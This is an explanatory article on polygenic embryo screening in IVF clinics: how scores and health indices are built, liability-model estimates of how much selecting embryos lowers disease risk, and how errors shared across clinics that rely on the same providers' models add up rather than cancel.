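# Correlated errors when many fertility clinics rely on the same embryo-ranking models

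## How clinics rank embryos by polygenic scores

Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a weighted sum of many common DNA variants that predicts a trait, such as height, or the risk of a disease, such as type 2 diabetes. Patients use the ranking to decide which embryo to transfer to the uterus first. Most fertility clinics lack the laboratory methods and statistical models to produce these scores, so they or their patients turn to specialised companies, called providers, each of which can serve many clinics. WAER (2026) reported that US professional societies for medical genetics and reproductive medicine say the science cannot yet yield reliable estimates. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rejects any use of the screening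 to select nonmedical traits.

### From egg retrieval to a ranked list

An IVF cycle begins with hormones that make several eggs ripen at once. A physician collects the eggs and an embryologist fertilises them in the laboratory. Over the next five to seven days, some of the fertilised eggs grow into blastocysts, which are hollow balls of cells. A cluster of cells inside can become the fetus, and the outer layer, the trophectoderm, forms much of the placenta. The biopsy takes cells only from this outer layer. *Validation of ART Calculator for Predicting the Number of Metaphase II Oocytes* describes a protocol in which embryologists open the embryo's shell with a laser, remove five to ten cells, freeze the embryo and send the cells to a reference laboratory.

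The number of candidates falls between egg collection and ranking. In a Shanghai case from *Prenatal diagnosis and preimplantation genetics testing of 3M syndrome*, 18 eggs yielded ten blastocysts. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, tested 181 embryos from 24 consecutive cases and found an abnormal number of chromosomes in 67. That left 114, an average of fewer than five per case, so clinics usually rank only a handful of embryos.

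A few cells hold very little DNA, so the laboratory first copies it many times, a step that can lose one parent's version at some positions. It then reads the DNA by sequencing or with an array, a chip that tests a fixed set of positions. The parents' genomes help fill the gaps. Each chromosome of an embryo is a patchwork of one parent's two copies, so an analyst who knows both parents' sequences only needs to find which stretches the embryo inherited. Kumar, Im and colleagues rebuilt the genomes of 110 embryos from ten couples this way in *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos* (2022). When they compared the results with the DNA of the children later born, 99.0 to 99.4% of the readings from day-5 biopsies were correct at the positions that the scores use.

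*ImputePGTA*, a method from the provider Herasight, applies the same idea to the far sparser data of a routine chromosome test, which reads each position of the genome only 0.002 to 0.004 times on average. For two embryos with such data, the scores differed from those of the born children by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, though two embryos are weak evidence of accuracy. The practical effect is still large, because any clinic that already runs the routine test can now have a distant company rank its patients' embryos.

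The provider reports each embryo's risk for each disease and often gives the embryo one overall score. Without these scores, embryologists rank embryos by morphology, meaning their appearance and pace of development under the microscope. The embryo with the best polygenic score may not be the one most likely to implant. Patients can choose the top-ranked embryo or only exclude those at high risk. Treff and colleagues describe a couple whose five-year-old son had type 1 diabetes. The couple had four embryos with normal chromosomes, and the provider flagged two as high risk because their scores were in the top 2% of a comparison population, which left the couple to choose between the other two.

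### How it differs from other embryo tests

Clinics have long offered three other genetic tests of embryos. PGT-M, for single-gene disease, detects a harmful variant that a parent is known to carry, such as one that causes cystic fibrosis. PGT-SR is for patients with a rearranged chromosome, who face a higher risk of miscarriage. PGT-A counts chromosomes, and clinics use it mainly to avoid transfers that would fail. The industry's name for polygenic embryo screening, PGT-P, groups it with these tests. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, avoid that name because the older tests are more diagnostic.

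A variant that clinics look for in PGT-M is usually rare, disrupts a gene in a way biologists at least partly understand, and makes disease likely or even certain. The variants in a polygenic score are common, mostly lie outside genes, and each shift the risk only slightly. Capalbo and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of people. Among those whose score puts them at three times the average risk, 70% still do not develop it.

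A good polygenic score also doesn't rule out a dangerous single variant. Kumar and colleagues studied a couple in which the mother carried a harmful variant of *BRCA1*, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Fourteen of the couple's embryos had a polygenic score for breast cancer below the population's midpoint, but nine of those had inherited the *BRCA1* variant. A clinic that used only the polygenic score could easily have ranked one of those nine first.

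### Where the weights come from

The weights come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). Researchers recruit a very large number of people, some with the disease and some without, and read each person's DNA at roughly 500,000 to a million positions where people commonly differ. They infer millions more from a reference set of fully sequenced genomes. They can do this because variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium, so one variant predicts its neighbours well. The researchers then test the variants one at a time, estimating how much each copy of a given version, or allele, raises or lowers the odds of the disease. This estimate is the variant's effect size.

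Most variants have tiny effects. For height, one copy adds about 0.1 to 1 millimetre, according to Porneso (2026) in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*. A variant in the score is usually only a marker near an unknown cause.

A person carries zero, one or two copies of each allele. The score multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of allele i, βᵢ is its weight, and m is the number of variants. The following example uses an invented disease score with three variants to compare two embryos from one couple. The weights are in log-odds, the usual unit for diseases.

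| Variant | Weight per copy | Copies in embryo A | Adds to A | Copies in embryo B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 2 | +0.20 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.06 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 1 | −0.04 | 2 | −0.08 |
| Score | | | 0.16 | | 0.08 |

Embryo B has the lower score and ranks first. The gap of 0.08 means embryo A's odds of disease are about 8% higher.

Real scores use thousands or millions of variants, and their weights are rarely the raw GWAS estimates, because neighbouring variants carry much of the same signal and a plain sum would count it several times. Treff and colleagues kept the 50,000 variants with the strongest statistical association in UK Biobank, a research collection of British volunteers' DNA and health records, then ran a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes weights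 for about 7.3 million variants and a method that favours variants with a known biological function. Two teams can therefore produce different scores from the same data.

A polygenic score varies continuously, but people either have a disease or do not. Geneticists relate the two through liability, an unobserved, normally distributed total of all risk factors, genetic and otherwise. People whose liability is above a threshold have the disease. A score's accuracy is measured by r², the share of the variance in liability that it explains, so a score with an r² of 0.10 leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. Selecting embryos with a modestly accurate score can still lower the risk of disease, because even a small reduction in liability can keep some people below the threshold.

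### Why sibling embryos differ

Capalbo and colleagues argue that the variance of a score among full siblings, such as a couple's embryos, can be as high as half its variance in the whole population. They are replying to some critics who have argued that siblings' scores must be too close together for a ranking to achieve much.

Polygenic scores vary less among a couple's embryos than in the population, with half the variance on average. For an allele with frequency p, the number of copies a person carries has a variance of 2p(1 − p). A parent creates differences among embryos only if they carry one copy of each version, which also has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Each embryo then has a ½ chance of receiving the allele, which gives a variance of ¼. Two parents together contribute an average of 2 × 2p(1 − p) × ¼ = p(1 − p), half the population variance. The same holds for every variant in the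 score, and so for the sum, provided that partners do not resemble each other in their scores. The standard deviation among siblings is therefore about 71% of that among strangers.

The more embryos there are to rank, the further the best one is likely to lie from the average. In the calculations that Capalbo and colleagues review, the benefit of ranking drops quickly below five embryos but reaches zero only when there is just one. Porneso overstates the case in holding that ranking fails with fewer than five embryos because they are too similar. The number of embryos doesn't affect how much any two of them differ.

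A more serious difficulty is that the weights can reflect more than a variant's direct effect. Most GWAS compare people from different families, who differ in ancestry and upbringing as well as in DNA. *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families*, from Orchid, another provider, names three influences that can mix with the direct effect: people's tendency to choose similar partners, the home environment that parents' own genes help to shape, and differences in allele frequency between ancestry groups. Siblings share their parents and their home, so whatever part of a score reflects those things is useless for choosing between them. Embryo ranking therefore depends on within-family accuracy, which is how well a score predicts differences between siblings. For cognitive and behavioural traits, this accuracy can be well below the published figure, according to *Utility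 of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, which cites evidence of at most a modest loss for diseases.

### From many scores to one health index

When a report covers ten or twenty diseases, no embryo is likely to have the lowest risk for all of them. Tellier, Eccles and colleagues (2021) argue in *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* that physicians, counsellors and patients therefore need a single number to rank embryos by. Most of the team worked for the provider Genomic Prediction, which developed a health index for this purpose. Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022) extended the index to 20 diseases in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*.

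The calculation has two steps. The team first converts each score into a lifetime risk. They fit one bell curve to the scores of people with the disease and another to the scores of people without it, and apply Bayes' rule:

r = π f₁(S) / [π f₁(S) + (1 − π) f₀(S)]

Here π is the share of the population with the disease, and f₁(S) and f₀(S) are the heights of the two curves at the embryo's score. The index then adds up the departures from average risk:

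I = Σ l_d (ρ_d − r_d)

For each disease d, ρ_d is the average lifetime risk, r_d is the embryo's predicted risk, and l_d is how many years the disease shortens life. A higher index means a longer predicted life.

The ranking can depend on the weights l_d. For example, heart disease might shorten life by five years and have an average risk of 20%, while a psychiatric illness shortens it by ten years and has an average risk of 1%. Embryo A has risks of 18% and 1.6%, and embryo B has risks of 20% and 0.8%. Embryo A scores 5 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.006 = +0.04 years and embryo B scores +0.02, so A ranks first. A clinic might double the weight of the psychiatric illness because it begins in youth and also impairs many of the years a patient does live. Embryo A's score would then fall to −0.02 and embryo B's would rise to +0.04, so B would rank first even though the predicted risks had not changed.

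Genetic data cannot settle which weight is right. Treff and colleagues acknowledged that their index counted only lost years of life and that patients may care more about some diseases than others. Widen and colleagues called their choice of diseases "partly idiosyncratic", since it depended on which good scores happened to exist. Their index uses both coronary artery disease and heart attack to rank embryos, but they left heart attack out of the measure they used to test it, because the two overlap so much that the same illness would have been counted twice. *An open source repo for embryo selection*, a free tool that converts scores into years of healthy life, acknowledges "several arbitrary choices", including whether a healthy year far in the future should count for less than one soon after birth.

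### What clinics can share

Two clinics that use the same provider share everything from the laboratory process to the report. Clinics that use rival providers can still have much in common, because the scores are built in several steps and the clinics can share any of them.

| Layer | What the clinics have in common | Errors that can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Research cohort | The same volunteers' DNA and health records | Too few people of some ancestries; unusually healthy volunteers; missing or wrong diagnoses |
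| GWAS results | The same estimated effect sizes | Chance errors in the estimates; effects of ancestry or upbringing that pass for effects of a variant |
| Scoring method | The same rules for weighting variants, or the same finished score | Signals counted twice; rare variants left out; markers that track the cause in only one population |
| Index weights | The same list of diseases and the same years of life lost | One view of which diseases matter most; outdated estimates of harm |
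| Provider | The same laboratory process, software and report | Misread alleles; wrong ancestry assignments; software faults |

The cohorts behind different providers' scores overlap. Herasight draws on UK Biobank, the Million Veteran Program in the US and FinnGen, which combines DNA from Finnish biobanks with national health registers. FinnGen's website lists the paper behind Herasight's scores, *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* by Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025). It also lists a paper on the scores of a competitor, Nucleus, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* by Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025). Treff and colleagues trained their scores on UK Biobank, and Kumar and colleagues calibrated theirs there. UK Biobank's volunteers are not a cross-section of any population. In the sibling pairs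 that Treff and colleagues analysed, 8.0% of the women had had breast cancer, against a lifetime risk of 12.3% in the general population. Some of that gap must reflect women who had not yet developed the disease, but a provider that used the lower figure as a lifetime risk would understate the risk to every family it served.

Anyone can also download finished polygenic scores from the PGS Catalog, a public library whose files include a breast cancer score with 872,060 variants. *Body Mass Index and Birth Weight Improve Polygenic Risk Score*, a study of type 2 diabetes, used weights downloaded from another group for about 6.5 million markers. Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, reported in 2025 that nine of Nucleus's disease scores appeared to be public models from the catalog. Nucleus has since published scores of its own. Outsiders can rarely check where a company's scores come from because,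 as the British charity Progress Educational Trust points out, companies often leave it unclear how they construct them.

Clinics that use different scoring methods may be less independent of one another than they seem. Monti, Eick and colleagues (2024) compared methods in 1.2 million people from five biobanks and found that accuracy varied more between biobanks than between methods. But this result is about accuracy, and two equally accurate scores can still rank different embryos first.

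The provider's own procedures also affect which scores a clinic receives. In the 24 cases reported by Treff and colleagues, software assigned each couple to an ancestry group, which determined the diseases the company tested for. It tested embryos of European ancestry for eleven diseases and those of Asian ancestry for three. The software had classified 228 of 229 test samples correctly, but a mistake would recur for similar couples at every clinic that used the same provider.

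### Shared error and ordinary bad luck

Any ranking can fail a particular family for reasons unrelated to clinics sharing a model. The biopsy may give a faulty reading, or a child with an excellent score may fall ill because of a rare variant or an infection. Such events make some families' results better and others' worse, so their effects largely cancel over thousands of families. If random noise throws each embryo's score off by 0.2 standard deviations, the average error over 10,000 families is about 0.002. A shared error is a mistake in a score that recurs in every family ranked with it, so it does not average out. For example, a bias of 0.02 in the same direction in every family remains 0.02 however many families there are.

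In the three-variant score above, suppose that variant 1 has no effect and got its weight of +0.10 only because the allele is common in a group with poor medical care. The correct scores are then −0.04 for embryo A and −0.02 for embryo B, so A should have ranked first. Every clinic whose model includes that weight makes the same mistake with embryos like these. The children selected still differ, because each couple's embryos carry different combinations of alleles. If all of a couple's embryos have the same number of copies of variant 1, the false weight doesn't affect their order. When it does change the order, it moves embryos with more copies of the same harmless allele down the ranking.

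A GWAS estimate also contains sampling error, which arises by chance, so a second study might have erred in the opposite direction. Once a provider fixes the estimate as a weight in its model, the same error affects every family's scores. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models built from the same components.

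How much harm this does depends on several things that researchers can calculate or measure. One is how much choosing the top-ranked embryo lowers the risk of disease, both in theory and in real siblings. Others are whether rival providers' scores agree closely enough for their errors to add up across clinics, and whether so many similar choices could reduce a population's genetic diversity. The harm also depends on which families face the most error, since accuracy varies with ancestry, and on which other traits patients select when they select against a disease, since one variant can influence several traits (pleiotropy). A further question is what tests a model should pass before hundreds of clinics rely on it.

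## Models of what choosing the top-ranked embryo achieves

Companies have offered polygenic embryo screening only since 2019, and most of the diseases they screen for appear in adulthood, so nobody can yet count the cases it has prevented. Researchers instead estimate the benefit with models, mainly the liability model. Their estimates also show how much a family loses if a shared error makes its ranking worthless.

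### The best of n embryos

Geneticists scale liability so that its standard deviation in the population is 1. A score with accuracy r² then has a variance of r² in the population and r²/2 among a couple's embryos. The embryo with the lowest score lies, on average, i(n) sibling standard deviations below the couple's average, where i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. Choosing that embryo lowers liability by an expected

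i(n) × √(r²/2)

*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, by Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, gives an r² of 0.10 as about the upper limit for most diseases in 2021. With that r², the sibling standard deviation is √0.05, or 0.224. For five embryos, i(n) is 1.16, so liability falls by 1.16 × 0.224 = 0.26 standard deviations.

If a disease affects 10% of people, its threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above average liability. The threshold lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average for selected embryos, and 6.2% of a normal distribution is beyond that point. Selected embryos also vary slightly less than randomly chosen ones, which lowers their risk to 5.9%. The absolute risk reduction is therefore 4.1 percentage points, and the relative risk reduction, which is that fall as a share of the starting risk, is 41%.

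The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of embryos and for a rarer disease, with r² still at 0.10.

| Embryos | i(n) | Fall in liability (standard deviations) | A 10% risk becomes | A 1% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 6.8% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 5.9% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 4.9% | 0.33% |

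Published results agree with this arithmetic. For schizophrenia, with a prevalence of 1%, an r² of 0.08 and five embryos, Lencz and colleagues report a relative risk reduction of 52%, and the formula gives the same figure. They also report that when one parent has a disease that affects 5% of the population, the child's risk falls from 10.0% to 5.8% with five embryos and an r² of 0.10. This is close to the worked example, although these couples start at 10% for a different reason.

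### Height and intelligence

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on traits that vary continuously. These traits have no threshold, and the gain is the formula's result multiplied by the trait's standard deviation. The team took the genomes of 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and 919 young Greek men, paired people on a computer and simulated embryos by recombining each pair's chromosomes. The team's polygenic scores explained 24.3% of the variance in height and 4.3% of the variance in intelligence.

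Choosing the top-scoring embryo of five added about 2.5 cm of height or 2.5 IQ points, close to the 2.4 cm and 2.6 points the formula gives. Improving the scores enough to double r² would raise the gain by 41%, compared with 32% for going from five embryos to ten.

These are averages, and a single family's result can be very different. Karavani and colleagues also had data on 28 families with about ten grown children each, and they treated each set of siblings as if they were embryos to choose from. The average gain in height matched the prediction. But the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the siblings' average in five. The 95% range around any one child's predicted height extended 9 or 10 cm in each direction.

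### Schizophrenia and Crohn's disease

Lencz and Shai Carmi, the senior authors of the 2019 paper, then led the 2021 study of disease. Its model divides an embryo's liability into three parts:

y = c + x + e

Here c is the average of the parents' scores, which all their embryos share, x is the embryo's own deviation from that average, and e is everything the score misses, including the environment. Selection acts only on x, so the relative reduction depends little on the parents' scores. The absolute reduction is larger for parents at high risk because their embryos start with a higher risk.

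The team checked the model with simulated couples. For schizophrenia they used the genomes of about 900 patients and 1,600 healthy people, and for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, about 150 patients and 100 healthy people. They drew 5,000 random pairs for each disease, simulated up to 20 embryos per pair and calculated every embryo's score and risk. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos cut the risk of either disease by up to about 45%. This was slightly less than the model predicted, probably because the simulated embryos' scores varied a little less than the model assumes.

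The simulation used real chromosomes, so its agreement with the model is good evidence that embryos' scores differ about as much as the model predicts. It is much weaker evidence about disease, because the team calculated each embryo's risk from a statistical relationship fitted to the same people who served as parents. If part of a score's accuracy came from differences between families, the simulation would have wrongly applied that part to embryos from the same couple.

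When a disease is rare, a relative risk reduction near 50% is small in absolute terms. For schizophrenia, it raises a child's chance of avoiding the disease from 99% to 99.5%. Capalbo and colleagues calculate that 200 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. For Crohn's disease, which affects about 0.5% of people, halving the risk lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point, or one case per 400 couples. The absolute reduction is larger for type 2 diabetes, which more than 20% of Americans develop. Lencz and colleagues calculate that a score with an r² of 0.17 would cut the risk by 43% when couples choose among five embryos, a reduction of more than eight percentage points.

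### Excluding high-risk embryos or taking the lowest score

Everything so far assumes that the couple transfers the embryo with the lowest score, which Lencz and colleagues call lowest-risk prioritization. Under the alternative, high-risk exclusion, the couple sets aside any embryo that scores above a cutoff and transfers one of the others at random. Doctors use polygenic scores in adults in a similar way, to find the few people at greatest risk. High-risk exclusion may also seem less troubling than choosing a "best" embryo.

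Excluding embryos with scores in the top 2%, the cutoff the provider used for the couple whose son had type 1 diabetes, reduces risk very little. The relative reduction stays below 10% for every disease the team modelled with an r² of 0.10 or less. In the worked example, people in the top 2% have a risk of about 29%, almost three times the average, but account for only about 6% of all cases. Most couples also have no embryo above the cutoff, so the test changes nothing for them. Exclusion lowers a 10% risk by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, compared with four points when the same couples choose the embryo with the lowest score.

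A stricter cutoff increases the benefit until it excludes somewhere between the top quarter and the top half of the score distribution. Beyond that, all of a couple's embryos often exceed the cutoff, and the couple then chooses among them at random under this strategy. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score also uses the differences among ordinary embryos, which are the only differences most couples have.

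A shared error in the weights affects exclusion only when it moves an embryo across the cutoff, but it can affect lowest-risk prioritization whenever two embryos have similar scores. Lowest-risk prioritization, the strategy that offers families a worthwhile benefit, therefore also exposes more of them to the provider's mistakes.

### Fewer embryos, failed transfers and longer lists of diseases

Many patients have fewer than five embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports embryo counts from a large fertility hospital in Changsha, China. In 4,382 cycles with PGT-A, the routine chromosome test, patients had an average of 1.69 embryos fit for transfer, and only 28% of cycles produced three or more. Patients who came to avoid a single-gene disease had an average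 of 3.11.

Wang and colleagues then simulated choosing embryos by a breast cancer score instead of by appearance. The chosen embryo ranked 12 percentile points lower for risk on average, and 10 points lower when they also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. Each earlier test leaves fewer embryos for the score to rank.

An embryo with normal chromosomes can also fail to implant or be miscarried, and the clinic then has to transfer the next one on the list. Earlier models left this out. In *PEStimate*, a free online calculator, Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) replaced the number of embryos with the number that would lead to a birth if transferred. That number is unknown when the couple chooses, so the calculator averages over its possible values.

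If each of the five embryos in the worked example has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the correction raises the expected risk among couples who have a child from 5.9% to 7.5% and shrinks the absolute reduction from 4.1 points to 2.5. For a couple with two such embryos, the expected risk falls only from 10% to 9.3%. Putting the average number of births into the old formula still overstates the benefit, because one birth fewer than average reduces the benefit more than one extra birth increases it.

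Klausner and colleagues consider a couple in which one partner has schizophrenia, assuming an average of four embryos, a 50% birth rate and an r² of 0.07. Choosing the top-ranked embryo lowers the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%, a relative reduction of 19%. They also criticise Genomic Prediction's calculator, which compares unrelated people. By the formula above, treating sibling embryos as unrelated overstates the fall in liability by 41%.

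Most couples who pay for a report will want to select against more than one of the diseases it covers. Karavani and colleagues show that if a couple gives equal weight to T diseases with independent scores, the gain for each is 1/√T of the gain from selecting against that disease alone. With five embryos and ten such diseases, each with a 10% risk and a score with an r² of 0.10, liability for each disease falls by 0.08 standard deviations and its risk falls to 8.6%. Selecting against only one of them would lower its liability by 0.26 standard deviations and its risk to 5.9%.

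Selecting against all ten diseases still gives a larger total benefit. Without screening, a child would develop an average of one of the ten diseases. Selecting against a single disease lowers that average to 0.96, and selecting against all ten lowers it to 0.86. Compared with single-disease selection, a general index gives more protection to a family with no history of a particular illness, but less to a family that fears one illness. These figures assume that the scores are unrelated, and conflicting scores would reduce the gain.

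### Why the same model supports opposite verdicts

The 2019 paper called the utility of screening "limited", and the 2021 paper found that it could bring substantial relative reductions. Reviewers asked whether the second contradicted the first. Lencz and colleagues replied with an example in which both descriptions are true. If selection raised a child's expected IQ by 2.5 points, few people would notice. But if an IQ below 70 were defined as a disorder, the same shift would cut the number of cases by about a third, because about a third of the people below 70 have an IQ between 67.5 and 70. Few people are far out in the tail of a normal distribution, so most cases lie just beyond the threshold and a small shift moves many of them across it.

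In *What's the use?*, a commentary published alongside the disease study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) nevertheless read the study as evidence that screening is not very useful, without disputing its calculations. They argued that parents may accept a test that avoids disease but object to choosing the "best" embryo, which leaves them with the strategy that achieves little, and that weighing many traits against one another soon becomes impossible. Both claims are about what parents want and cannot be tested with the liability model.

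Companies tend to present the relative reduction in risk, which looks more impressive than the absolute reduction. Orchid's *Polygenic embryo screening and your family* gives the example of a 35% lower risk of schizophrenia when a couple chooses among eight embryos. From a starting risk of 1%, that would be a reduction of about a third of a percentage point. The absolute figure is more useful to a couple deciding whether to go through IVF for the sake of the test, because they can weigh it against the cost and the medical risks. A small absolute reduction can still matter to a health system, since half a percentage point across 10,000 families is 50 cases of schizophrenia. If those families all relied on a worthless score, they would fail to prevent those cases.

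The importance of even the absolute figure depends on what crossing the threshold changes. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates selection against a high body mass index. With ten embryos, the index falls by only one or two points, but the number of people above 40, the essay's cutoff for obesity, falls by almost 45%. Someone who moves from 41 to just under 40 no longer counts as obese but has nearly all the same health problems. For cancer, crossing the threshold makes a real difference, because a person either has a malignant tumour or does not.

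The essay suggests that psychiatric disorders may be more like body weight. In its simulation of a schizophrenia-like condition, most of the replacement children who avoided the full diagnosis still had a liability in the top 5% of the population. However, the simulation held the environment fixed, which made each replacement more similar to the original child than a real sibling would be. The simulation shows that children who avoid a diagnosis can still have milder symptoms, but it probably exaggerates how often this happens.

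### Correct weights, a stable environment and one family at a time

All these results depend on the r² that the user enters, which should be the score's within-family accuracy in the population the couple comes from. If a provider enters 0.10 but the within-family value is 0.05, the risk in the worked example falls to 7.0%, not 5.9%. Lencz and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound. Turley and colleagues applied the liability model to nine diseases and found a median relative risk reduction of only 22% from ten embryos for couples of European ancestry, and less for others. The model also assumes that liability comes from very many small effects, so it does not suit families with a variant of large effect, such as a harmful *BRCA1* variant.

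The models also assume that a score will predict disease as well in several decades as it does in adults today. Capalbo and colleagues think this unlikely. Current scores for lifespan partly measure a genetic tendency to smoke, which will matter less if fewer people smoke, and heart attacks may become easier to prevent. Such a change would make a score less accurate for every family that had used it, long after they had chosen their embryos.

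Finally, the models calculate the expected benefit for one family at a time. They represent a mistaken weight only as a lower r², as if it added random noise to each embryo's score. The expected benefit depends on r², the starting risk and the number of embryos that could be born, and the formula has no term for whether errors coincide across families. The result is therefore the same for 10,000 families ranked with one score as for 10,000 families ranked with many different scores of equal accuracy.

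## How shared errors add up across clinics, and how far different scores agree

Sharing a score changes how far the number of cases families prevent can be from the expected number, but it does not change the expected number itself.

Suppose 150 clinics each rank embryos for 100 couples, and every couple chooses among five embryos to avoid a disease with a 10% risk. A score with an r² of 0.10 lowers the risk by 4.1 percentage points, which prevents about 615 cases among the 15,000 children. Suppose also that any score has a 10% chance of being worthless because of an unnoticed mistake. The expected number of prevented cases is then about 554, whether the clinics use separate scores or share one. If each clinic has its own score and the mistakes are independent, about 15 clinics will have a worthless one, and the total will very probably be between 520 and 585, ignoring chance variation in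 who falls ill. If all 150 clinics use the same score, there is a 90% chance of preventing about 615 cases and a 10% chance of preventing none.

### Averaging errors over clinics

Let eᵢ be the error in clinic i's score, such as the amount by which its weight for one variant is too high or too low. Each error has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of any two clinics have a correlation of ρ. The error then has two parts:

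eᵢ = s + uᵢ

Here s is the part that all the clinics have in common, with a variance of ρσ², and uᵢ is the clinic's own part, with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over N clinics divides the variance of the clinics' own parts by N but does nothing to s. The average error therefore has a variance of

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The table gives its standard deviation.

| Correlation between clinics' errors (ρ) | 10 clinics | 150 clinics | Unlimited clinics |
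|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32σ | 0.08σ | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44σ | 0.33σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.3 | 0.61σ | 0.55σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.8 | 0.91σ | 0.90σ | 0.89σ |
| 1 | σ | σ | σ |

If errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error across 150 clinics is about a twelfth of the standard deviation at a single clinic. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging across clinics barely reduces the standard deviation, and opening more clinics would not help. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation of the average four times as large as it would be with independent errors.

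When clinics make independent errors in the weight of one variant, some favour the allele and others avoid it, so these choices nearly cancel nationally. A shared error leads couples everywhere to select in the same direction.

Clinics that use the same provider have identical scores, so the spread of the average error across clinics depends on the number of separate scores. If three providers with independent errors each serve 50 clinics, the average error has a standard deviation of σ/√3, or 0.58σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one provider's error. This is the same as for three clinics with independent errors. If the three providers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.82σ.

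### Which errors cancel

Chance differences in inheritance average out across many couples, as do random misreadings of biopsies. One couple's five embryos may all, by chance, carry many risk alleles, but the next couple's embryos inherit their chromosomes independently. Errors from a faulty probe on a DNA array do not average out, because the probe misreads the same variant in every embryo the laboratory tests.

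Errors from wrong weights, or from a research cohort that differs from the patients, also do not cancel out. *The average individual genome* gives an example from UK Biobank, based on scores for 28 common diseases. About one in five participants of European ancestry had a score in the top 1% for at least one disease, compared with almost one in three of the other participants. A few scores caused most of the gap, because some of their variants differ in frequency between populations. According to the paper, the gap is probably an artefact and a poor guide to actual disease risk.

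If such an error raises the scores of all of a couple's embryos equally, the ranking doesn't change. But the couple's report will overstate every embryo's risk, and a clinic that excludes embryos that score above a fixed cutoff may exclude all of them.

### What the theory of hiring adds

Most of the theory of algorithmic monoculture concerns employers who screen job applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rely on its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's recruiter, or on an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

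The result needs two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better by using a fresh ranking than by taking the runner-up on the first firm's list. It must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since that leaves stronger candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had kept their recruiters.

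The second condition does not hold for fertility clinics. Couples at different clinics do not compete for embryos, so one couple's more accurate score does not make another couple worse off. The paradox therefore does not arise, and a couple should prefer the more accurate score no matter how many others use it.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends the theory to many firms and applicants. Each firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus an error. When firms make separate estimates, an applicant gets a job if the highest estimate is above the hiring cutoff, so a strong applicant whom one firm underrates can still be hired by another. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches hiring only the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. When all firms share one estimate, adding firms does not correct its error.

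That correction works because many firms judge the same person. An embryo normally gets one score from one provider, so if 150 clinics used 150 different scores, the errors would cancel in the national total but no couple's choice would be more accurate.

Peng and Garg also found advantages in sharing. More applicants get a job at the firm they like best, because those who do well with one firm do well with all of them. Sharing does not leave more people unemployed, since the number of jobs is fixed, although some strong candidates become more likely to miss out. Applicants who can send many applications also gain less from doing so. Only this last advantage has a parallel in IVF. If scores had independent errors, wealthy couples could buy several and average them, while a couple with access to only one could not reduce its errors this way.

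### Failing the same people everywhere

A shared model may also fail the same people repeatedly. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, all three will reject 0.4³, or 6.4%, of them. If the actual figure is 12.8%, the ratio is 2.

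The team also devised a version for groups, which suits decision-makers who never see the same individuals, such as clinics in different cities. It multiplies the failure rates within each group, averages the results over the groups and divides by the product of the overall failure rates. For example, suppose half of all couples belong to group A and half to group B, and a score picks the wrong embryo for 20% of couples in A and 40% in B. If two clinics both have this pattern, the ratio is

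(0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.4²) / 0.3² = 1.11

If the second clinic's score has the opposite pattern, the ratio is 0.89. Each clinic picks the wrong embryo for 30% of couples in either case, but when the scores have the same pattern, couples in group B cannot do better by switching clinics.

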